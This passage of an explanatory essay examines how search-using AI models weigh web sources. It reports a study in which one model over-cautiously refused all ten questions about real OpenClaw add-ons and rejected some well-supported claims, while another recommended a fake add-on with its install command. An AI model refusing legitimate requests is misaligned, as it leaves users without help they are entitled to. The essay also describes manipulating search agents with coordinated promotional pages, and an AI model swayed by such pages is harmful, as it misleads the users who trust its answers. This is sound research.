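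The true share is probably higher. Pangram made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half written by people and half by AI, but it missed 31 percent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The researchers also checked 200 of the pages it flagged, and none disclosed using AI.

AI-generated pages make it harder to judge a page by its style, though they aren't necessarily wrong, and the audit didn't check their accuracy. About 97 percent of those in the audit came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, so many were probably on sites that nobody has rated. Others were on respected sites, including a US government library of research papers, so a page on a trusted site can still be AI-generated.

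### How often do misleading pages work?

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, measured what happens once misleading pages reach a model. Their test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Thirteen models each answered every question seven times, once with ordinary search results and six times with results that included pages promoting a particular product or service. That makes 308 cases per model. The success rate is the share of the 264 manipulated cases in which the model recommended what the pages promoted:

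| Model | All manipulated cases | One authoritative-looking page | Several pages that seem to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% |

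When the agreeing pages also seemed to build on each other, the average success rate rose to 37.2 percent. Direct instructions to the model succeeded in only 0.3 percent of cases. Models have apparently learned to ignore instructions on web pages, but many still accept text that looks like evidence.

These rates apply only once the misleading pages have reached the search results, so success on the open web should be rarer. But the rates also leave out some of the damage, because with the most effective kind of manipulation, 15 percent of the answers that didn't recommend the product still moved noticeably towards it.

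Telling models to scrutinise sources, compare them and look for signs of manipulation helped only partly. The manipulation's success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 percent for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 percent for MiniMax M2.7. Having a model check its finished answer may not help much either. On consumer technology questions, models gave their own manipulated answers an average credibility score of 0.61 out of 1, while an outside judge gave them 0.30.

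### Copies and apparent agreement

Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to accept a recommendation when more sources seemed to support it. The success rate was 39 percent with one distinct source, 55 percent with two and 77 percent with three. Showing the same source two or three times, or changing its position in the results, made almost no difference.

This seems to contradict the laboratory experiment by Schuster and colleagues, in which showing the same table twice changed models' answers. Those models had only two conflicting tables to choose between, so a second copy doubled the text on one side. In SearchGEO, even three copies competed with seven other results. Schuster and colleagues also measured any change in an answer's probability, whereas SearchGEO counts only outright recommendations, so copies could have had an effect too small to register.

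The SearchGEO comparison used only one model, and the repeated page was of a different type from the distinct pages, so it doesn't show that search-using models in general are immune to repetition.

Gemini 3 Flash correctly ignored the copies, but it treated different pages as if they had different origins. A filter that deletes duplicates wouldn't correct this because it would remove the copies, which had no effect, and keep the distinct pages, which did have one. Tang and colleagues recommend treating all pages from a coordinated group as dependent evidence. The group's behaviour can reveal the coordination even if the wording varies, for example when several accounts post about the same obscure brand on the same day.

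### Rejecting the real thing

A model can avoid every fake product by rejecting everything unfamiliar, including real products. Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in a smaller test about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant. With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answer to any of ten questions. On eight, it rejected OpenClaw itself or the idea of using one of its add-ons. GPT-5.4 mini answered all ten well.

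The two models that had done best in the main test failed in opposite ways when the results included misleading pages. Claude refused all ten times, while GPT-5.4 mini recommended the fake add-on every time and gave the command to install it.

Claude's caution depended on what the add-on would do. When four of the tasks were changed to involve only reading information, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, it stopped rejecting OpenClaw but gave a useful answer only a quarter of the time. It didn't reject any real products in eleven questions about other software, so the problem may be limited to OpenClaw. However, the same model declined to accept a fifth of the well-supported claims in LaunderBench.

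Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion can penalise small publishers who describe their products honestly. A new company's own website may be the only detailed source about what it sells. If 5 of 100 unfamiliar products are fake, a model that rejects all 100 avoids the 5 fakes but wrongly rejects 95 real products. That trade-off might be acceptable for software with access to someone's bank account, but not for a bicycle. A model can report that it found no independent evidence without calling the product fake.

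### Signs that are costly to fake

Publishers of unreliable pages will copy any visible sign of reliability that models reward. Suppose 60 percent of reliable health pages quote a named doctor, compared with 15 percent of unreliable ones. A quotation then has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the page being reliable. If unreliable publishers learn that quotations attract citations and add them until 60 percent of their pages have one, the ratio falls to 1, so a quotation no longer helps a model identify reliable pages, even though those pages haven't changed.

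The partisan sites that resemble local newspapers have already done this with the look of local news. Google has responded to GEO by extending its spam rules to attempts to manipulate AI answers, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that such attempts are difficult to stop at the source. A model should therefore rely more on signs that cost a dishonest publisher much more than an honest one:

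| Sign | Cheap imitation | Harder to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Long record | An old account with little on it | Years of reports that others have checked |
| Corrections | Articles correcting other people's claims | Admitting one's own serious errors |
| References | A link to a study on the seller's website | A document that the publisher doesn't control |

The network Tang and colleagues studied shows that an old account may not have a long posting record. It included 250 accounts with old registrations that had only recently begun to post, and 69 that had been silent for at least a year. But the researchers found no main Bilibili account that had posted ordinary articles for a year before turning to promotion. On 68 percent of the main Bilibili accounts, the first article was a promotion.

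The network may not have needed a longer record, since AI assistants cited its pages anyway. If AI assistants began to cite only sites with long records, agencies could use AI to fill an archive with harmless articles and spread the cost over many clients (one account in the study promoted 44). A long record is therefore good evidence only if it contains claims that others could check, and if someone other than the publisher can confirm when those claims were published.

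Publishers can imitate corrections too. In September 2026, the bicycle campaign abruptly switched from rankings to articles that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" position. These articles looked like corrections but did the brand no harm. A newspaper that admits it got a drug's dosage wrong risks losing readers, and the original article shows that the mistake was real. A publisher could still invent trivial mistakes to correct, so a model should consider how serious each mistake was.

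A link to a primary document is useful only if the model opens it and finds the claim there. It also matters who controls the document. Germain found that some AI answers about one company's medical product relied on a fake study the company had put online. Court judgments, official statistics and public registers of clinical trials are harder for a company to tamper with because somebody else keeps them. When Tang and colleagues asked about a stock-advice company that the network promoted, 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised the company.

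The more a publisher could gain by faking a sign of reliability, the harder that sign needs to be to fake. A seller of hot-dog novelties wouldn't maintain a news site for five years to win one recommendation, but someone selling fraudulent investments might. New publishers haven't had time to build a record or a history of corrections, but a nurse who started a blog yesterday can link to the beetroot trial's entry in a public register, which a model can check immediately.

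## Who should set the weights, and what can go wrong?

A public register of clinical trials helps a model only if someone has decided that a register counts for more than a blog. That decision can fall to a company that rates publishers, to the AI company, to a community of volunteers or to the person asking the question. A publisher that thinks it deserves better has very different chances with each of them:

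| Who decides | What they go by | What a publisher can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| A rating company, such as NewsGuard | Fixed criteria for journalistic practice | Reply to the analysts, or change its practices and hope for a better score |
| The AI company | Its search system, training and written instructions | Very little, since it rarely learns how much it counts |
| Wikipedia's editors | Arguments about accuracy and editorial control | Bring new evidence to a new discussion |
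| The user | Anything they like | Win the user over |

Since 2018, NewsGuard's journalists have scored news sites out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether a site repeatedly publishes falsehoods, corrects its errors, avoids deceptive headlines, and discloses who owns and finances it. A tabloid can therefore lose points for deceptive headlines but not for relying on advertising, as long as it discloses that funding. This fits the evidence, which is much stronger on how click incentives affect headlines than on advertising-funded outlets as a group. NewsGuard's analysts ask a site for comment before giving it a poor rating, but the company makes the final decision on scores.

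Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of the sources they argue about most. When a long discussion ends, an experienced editor summarizes the outcome based on the strength of the arguments, not just the number of votes. The list then describes the source as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, with links to the discussions. In 2017, editors decided to stop citing the Daily Mail, a British tabloid, in most cases. Some outlets have separate entries for different subjects, which few other rating schemes offer.

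The list is a limited guide for a search-using model. A source gets onto it because editors keep disagreeing about it, so a source's absence tells us nothing about its reliability. The editors are also self-selected volunteers looking for references for an encyclopedia. An encyclopedia can wait a week for a better report, but someone asking about this morning's flood needs an answer now.

### What the AI companies have written down

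AI companies' published instructions are much less specific. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Claude should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites", but the passage doesn't define either kind. Anthropic also warns that media "optimized for engagement or attention" can fail people's long-term interests, but this warning is about how Claude itself should behave, not whether it should trust such media less.

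OpenAI has written more about its models' answers than about the sources they use. In an October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI promises "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it adds that it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". That commitment matters because a company whose AI product profited from attention would have the same incentive as the tabloids whose weight it sets.

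OpenAI has kept revising the document. Its *Model Release Notes* mention an August 2026 update on questions with false or unsupported premises, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists another in October on topics including memory and personalisation.

Google has long published detailed instructions for the people it pays to assess search results. It asks them to consider a page's experience, expertise, authority and above all trustworthiness, to look up what others say about the site, and to expect more from pages about health or money. Google uses their ratings to test changes to its search system, but a rating doesn't directly change a page's rank. A site that Google has penalised for spam can ask for another review, but a site that merely ranks low has no comparable procedure.

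In practice, search software and model training determine whether the Kalamazoo Beacon counts for less than a real local newspaper, and outsiders can't inspect either one. None of these passages settles whether it should count for less.

Businesses that build products on a model can also influence the weights. Anthropic wants Claude to follow these businesses' instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one, but to require more context when an instruction could do more harm. It also tells Claude to assume that users may not see the instructions. A pharmacy chain could presumably tell its assistant to prefer the chain's own health pages, and a customer who asked about beetroot might never find out.

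Letting users set the weights avoids that problem but gives them a difficult task. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24 percent of Americans who get news from chatbots said they found it easy to tell what was true. Many people also enjoy news that matches their views, so users may well block the other side's newspapers if they can.

### NewsGuard's scores in ChatGPT and Gemini

NewsGuard (2026) announced on 12 May that its ratings now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses. NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, puts a score next to each source that an answer cites and gives access to a longer explanation. The announcement therefore does not mean that OpenAI or Google has adopted the ratings. When ChatGPT cited TASS, a Russian state news agency, in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, subscribers saw a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with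 maximum caution".

The extension labels sources but doesn't change how much weight ChatGPT gives them. The score appears only after ChatGPT has found TASS, weighed it, and written a sentence. Subscribers may then ignore the sentence, but everyone else reads it without a warning.

NewsGuard has since begun to set weights as well. In June, it launched a chatbot that takes its news from 12,000 publishers vetted by NewsGuard's journalists and pays them for cited work (NewsGuard, 2026). A news site that fails the vetting has a weight of zero. According to CNN (2026), the chatbot can also use thousands of other vetted resources, such as government websites.

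So the same company now rates publishers, pays some of them and audits chatbots that compete with its own. That competition gives it another reason to find fault with the chatbots it audits. Its rating determines whether a publisher can earn anything from the company's chatbot. The published criteria make mistakes easier to spot, but an AI company that bought the ratings would be relying on a competitor. A publisher with a complaint would have to take it to a company that gains from the result.

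### The dispute in the United States

American officials accuse NewsGuard of using its ratings to suppress conservative media. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Andrew Ferguson, who soon became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in November 2024 that NewsGuard had "led collusive ad-boycotts". He later said it seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025, the FTC, which enforces competition law, demanded the company's records back to 2018.

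NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages and then sued in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for its journalism. In its complaint, NewsGuard (2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that it isn't the government's role to "un-bias" private expression. The FTC denied that its demand was retaliation and withdrew it in April.

By then, the FTC had also reached a settlement that affected NewsGuard's business. Advertising agencies buy ad space for other companies, and some use ratings to keep those ads off unreliable sites. The FTC and eight states alleged that WPP, Publicis and Dentsu had agreed on a common standard for "misinformation" instead of competing over standards. The resulting court orders bar the three from directing ad money according to a site's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks them to. An earlier order effectively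 stopped Omnicom, another large agency, from using NewsGuard. R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* points out that these limits stayed in place after the FTC withdrew its demand.

A federal judge refused to suspend the Omnicom condition because NewsGuard hadn't shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges also asked its lawyer what harm it had suffered. In a similar case, a court blocked the FTC's demand for records from Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog. Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* explains that the judge thought Media Matters was likely to prove retaliation.

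The complaint about competition deserves attention even if you think the ratings are fair. If every large agency uses the same list, an outlet rated wrongly on it has no other large agency to turn to. The same would be true if every AI company bought the same ratings.

The settlement also leaves advertisers free to ask for ratings themselves. A reader who installs NewsGuard's extension makes a similar choice. But an AI company that built the scores into every answer would be choosing for all its users. The orders apply to advertising agencies, but an AI company that did this could face the same accusations. It might then avoid a rating because a regulator dislikes it, even if the rating is accurate.

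NewsGuard says that Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, instigated the FTC's campaign. If that is true, only publishers with friends in government have this extra way to challenge a rating.

### When the raters agree

One reply to the charge of bias is that different raters give similar scores. Lin and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings of news sites and found them highly consistent. According to Yang and Menczer, the six were NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, the Iffy index of unreliable sources and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one list of 11,520 sites, which later studies have used as the standard for judging AI models.

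This agreement is good evidence that a site's score doesn't depend much on which rater an AI company chooses. If NewsGuard had invented its low scores to hurt conservatives, five other lists probably wouldn't look so similar.

The agreement between the lists is weaker evidence that the scores are right. The raters mostly share a professional idea of good journalism, and they can read each other's ratings. The Iffy index also takes its sites from those that Media Bias/Fact Check has rated poorly, so two of the six lists agree because one draws on the other.

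High overall agreement can also hide disagreement where it matters. Suppose two raters judge 100 sites, of which 45 are obviously careful, 35 obviously publish hoaxes and 20 are hard to judge. If both raters get the obvious ones right and each tosses a coin for the rest, they will still agree on about 90 of the 100. But a model gains little from a rating of Reuters or a known hoax site. Ratings would help it most with the 20 hard cases, where these raters' judgments are random.

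Lists also go out of date. When Yang and Menczer looked for the 11,520 sites among the 5.5 million most popular, they found only 7,523. Some of the missing sites had shut down, and others may have had too few visitors to rank.

### Bias, and who gets left out

Suppose a company gives a failing grade to 30 percent of right-leaning sites and 15 percent of left-leaning ones. The gap alone doesn't show whether the company is biased or the right-leaning sites publish more falsehoods. A better test would draw stories at random from both groups of sites, remove the publishers' names, and have conservative and progressive checkers look for errors in all of them. If both the conservative and the progressive checkers found more errors at the right-leaning sites, the company's politics probably wouldn't explain the gap. The random draw matters because a company that mainly checks stories someone complained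 about will find more errors at outlets that draw more complaints.

Removing ratings wouldn't make AI answers neutral. Models' own judgements of news sites mostly lean left, and a system that ranks pages only by relevance favours whichever side publishes more, as may have happened in NewsGuard's election audit. When a rating comes with published reasons, critics can at least dispute them.

The objection that ratings harm small and new outlets is harder to answer. NewsGuard says that its ratings cover more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95 percent of engagement. This is an efficient way to cover what people read, but it measures coverage by attention, so the least popular outlets are the most likely to be unrated. Even a good newspaper is likely to go unrated if few raters read its language. If AI products then cite and pay only rated publishers, the others will find it harder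 to survive long enough to be rated.

The harm is smaller if a system separates unknown sites from bad ones, as the Admiralty Code does, and reads the evidence that unknown sites provide. If a small Kenyan newspaper links to a court judgment in Swahili, a model can read the judgment even if no rater in New York knows the language. Publishers should also be able to request a rating for free. None of this helps much with a local exclusive based on an unnamed official, because the reader has to rely on the newspaper's record. The system will sometimes give an honest new outlet less weight than it deserves, which is acceptable only when a wrong answer would do serious harm.

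### When official sources are wrong

Schemes that favour official institutions rely on those institutions being independent and competent. In March 2020, the World Health Organization told the public, as a fact, that Covid-19 was not airborne. Outside scientists with less impressive titles disagreed and had better arguments, and the organisation later accepted that the virus does spread through the air. A model that weighted the organisation's original statement very heavily, and counted each health ministry that repeated it as further confirmation, would have rated a false claim as almost certainly true.

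Most schemes would rate the FTC's page about the advertising agencies near the top because it is on a government website. But the FTC was a party to the case. It opens the page by announcing action to stop "collusion", as if that were established, and further down describes the same conduct as having happened "according to the FTC's complaint". The agencies settled, so no trial tested the allegation. A model asked whether they colluded should treat the page as excellent evidence of what the FTC alleged and what the orders contain, and as one side's account of everything else. Models should treat NewsGuard's pages about its lawsuit the same way.

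Official sources still deserve a high starting weight on many subjects, since a statistics office usually knows more about unemployment than a blogger does. The weight should fall when an institution is defending its own conduct, has had its experts replaced by a new government, or offers no evidence that others can check. Dissent also needs care, because sellers of quack remedies say the authorities are wrong too, so a dissenter's data should count for more than the fact that they disagree.

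Attention-funded outlets can likewise be better than their business model suggests. BuzzFeed became famous for shareable quizzes and lists, but its newsroom won a Pulitzer Prize in 2021 for exposing detention camps in Xinjiang, in western China. The reporters used satellite images that others could examine. A system that marked down everything BuzzFeed published would have marked down this investigation too. Wikipedia's editors dealt with this by listing BuzzFeed News separately from BuzzFeed, and an AI company could do the same for any newsroom with its own editors and record.

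### One mistake, repeated millions of times

About 10 percent of people use AI chatbots for news every week, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to a Reuters Institute survey that CNN cites. A librarian who wrongly distrusts a good newspaper keeps it from a few hundred visitors, but an AI company that makes the same mistake removes it from its answers everywhere, and readers and the newspaper might not notice.

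The danger is greater if companies share a list. Suppose each of four AI companies has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly excluding a particular newspaper. The chance that all four exclude it is about 1 in 160,000. If all four buy the same ratings, and those ratings have a 5 percent chance of being wrong about the newspaper, the chance that all four exclude it rises to 1 in 20. This is a reason to use several raters who don't copy each other, even if one is slightly more accurate than the rest.

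There is also a case for letting outsiders examine the weights. Some researchers already test whether a model's answers change when they swap publishers' names, but they would learn more if companies disclosed which ratings they use and how they treat unrated sites. A company that pays certain publishers for their articles should disclose that too, since it has a reason to cite them.

Full disclosure would also help publishers who tailor their writing to the AI model. Companies could therefore explain the signals that are hard to fake and withhold how their software detects networks of fake accounts.

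### Should the reader be told?

A search system makes too many small ranking decisions per question for anyone to read a list of them. The reader needs an explanation when the answer relies on a source with a stake in the claim, or when leaving a source out changes the conclusion. Often a few words are enough. For example, a model can write that a company selling beetroot capsules reports good results from a trial with forty volunteers. A reader with high blood pressure then knows who is behind the claim and can see why it counts for less.

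A fact about the source usually works better than a score. A NewsGuard rating of 15 out of 100 means little to someone who doesn't know or trust NewsGuard, but anyone can check that the Russian government owns TASS. Facts are also fairer to the publisher, which can correct a wrong statement about its owner far more easily than it can dispute a score.

AI companies have a reason not to disclose how they weigh sources, because a newspaper might sue over a published remark about its reliability but is unlikely to notice an unannounced drop in rank. A newspaper that doesn't know it was downgraded can't get a mistake corrected. The Daily Mail disagreed with Wikipedia's editors, but it could read their reasons. In its principles, OpenAI promises people "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior", which would seem to cover the weight given to a well-known newspaper.

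Checking the cited sources doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic advises users to review the sources Claude cites, since the quality of its answers depends on them, but users can't review a page that the system dropped without notice.

If a model attaches warnings to only a few sources, readers may assume that someone has vetted all the others, so the model should also mention when an important claim comes from a site that nobody has checked. But if there were too many warnings, people would learn to skip them.

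A model can filter out some pages without mentioning them. A person shopping for a bicycle doesn't need to hear about every fake shop it removed, unless they ask about one by name. Silence does more harm when the model finds no other pages. If it discards ten pages by capsule sellers and finds nothing else, saying "there is little information about this" would mislead the man. It should tell him that the only people recommending the capsules are the ones who sell them.
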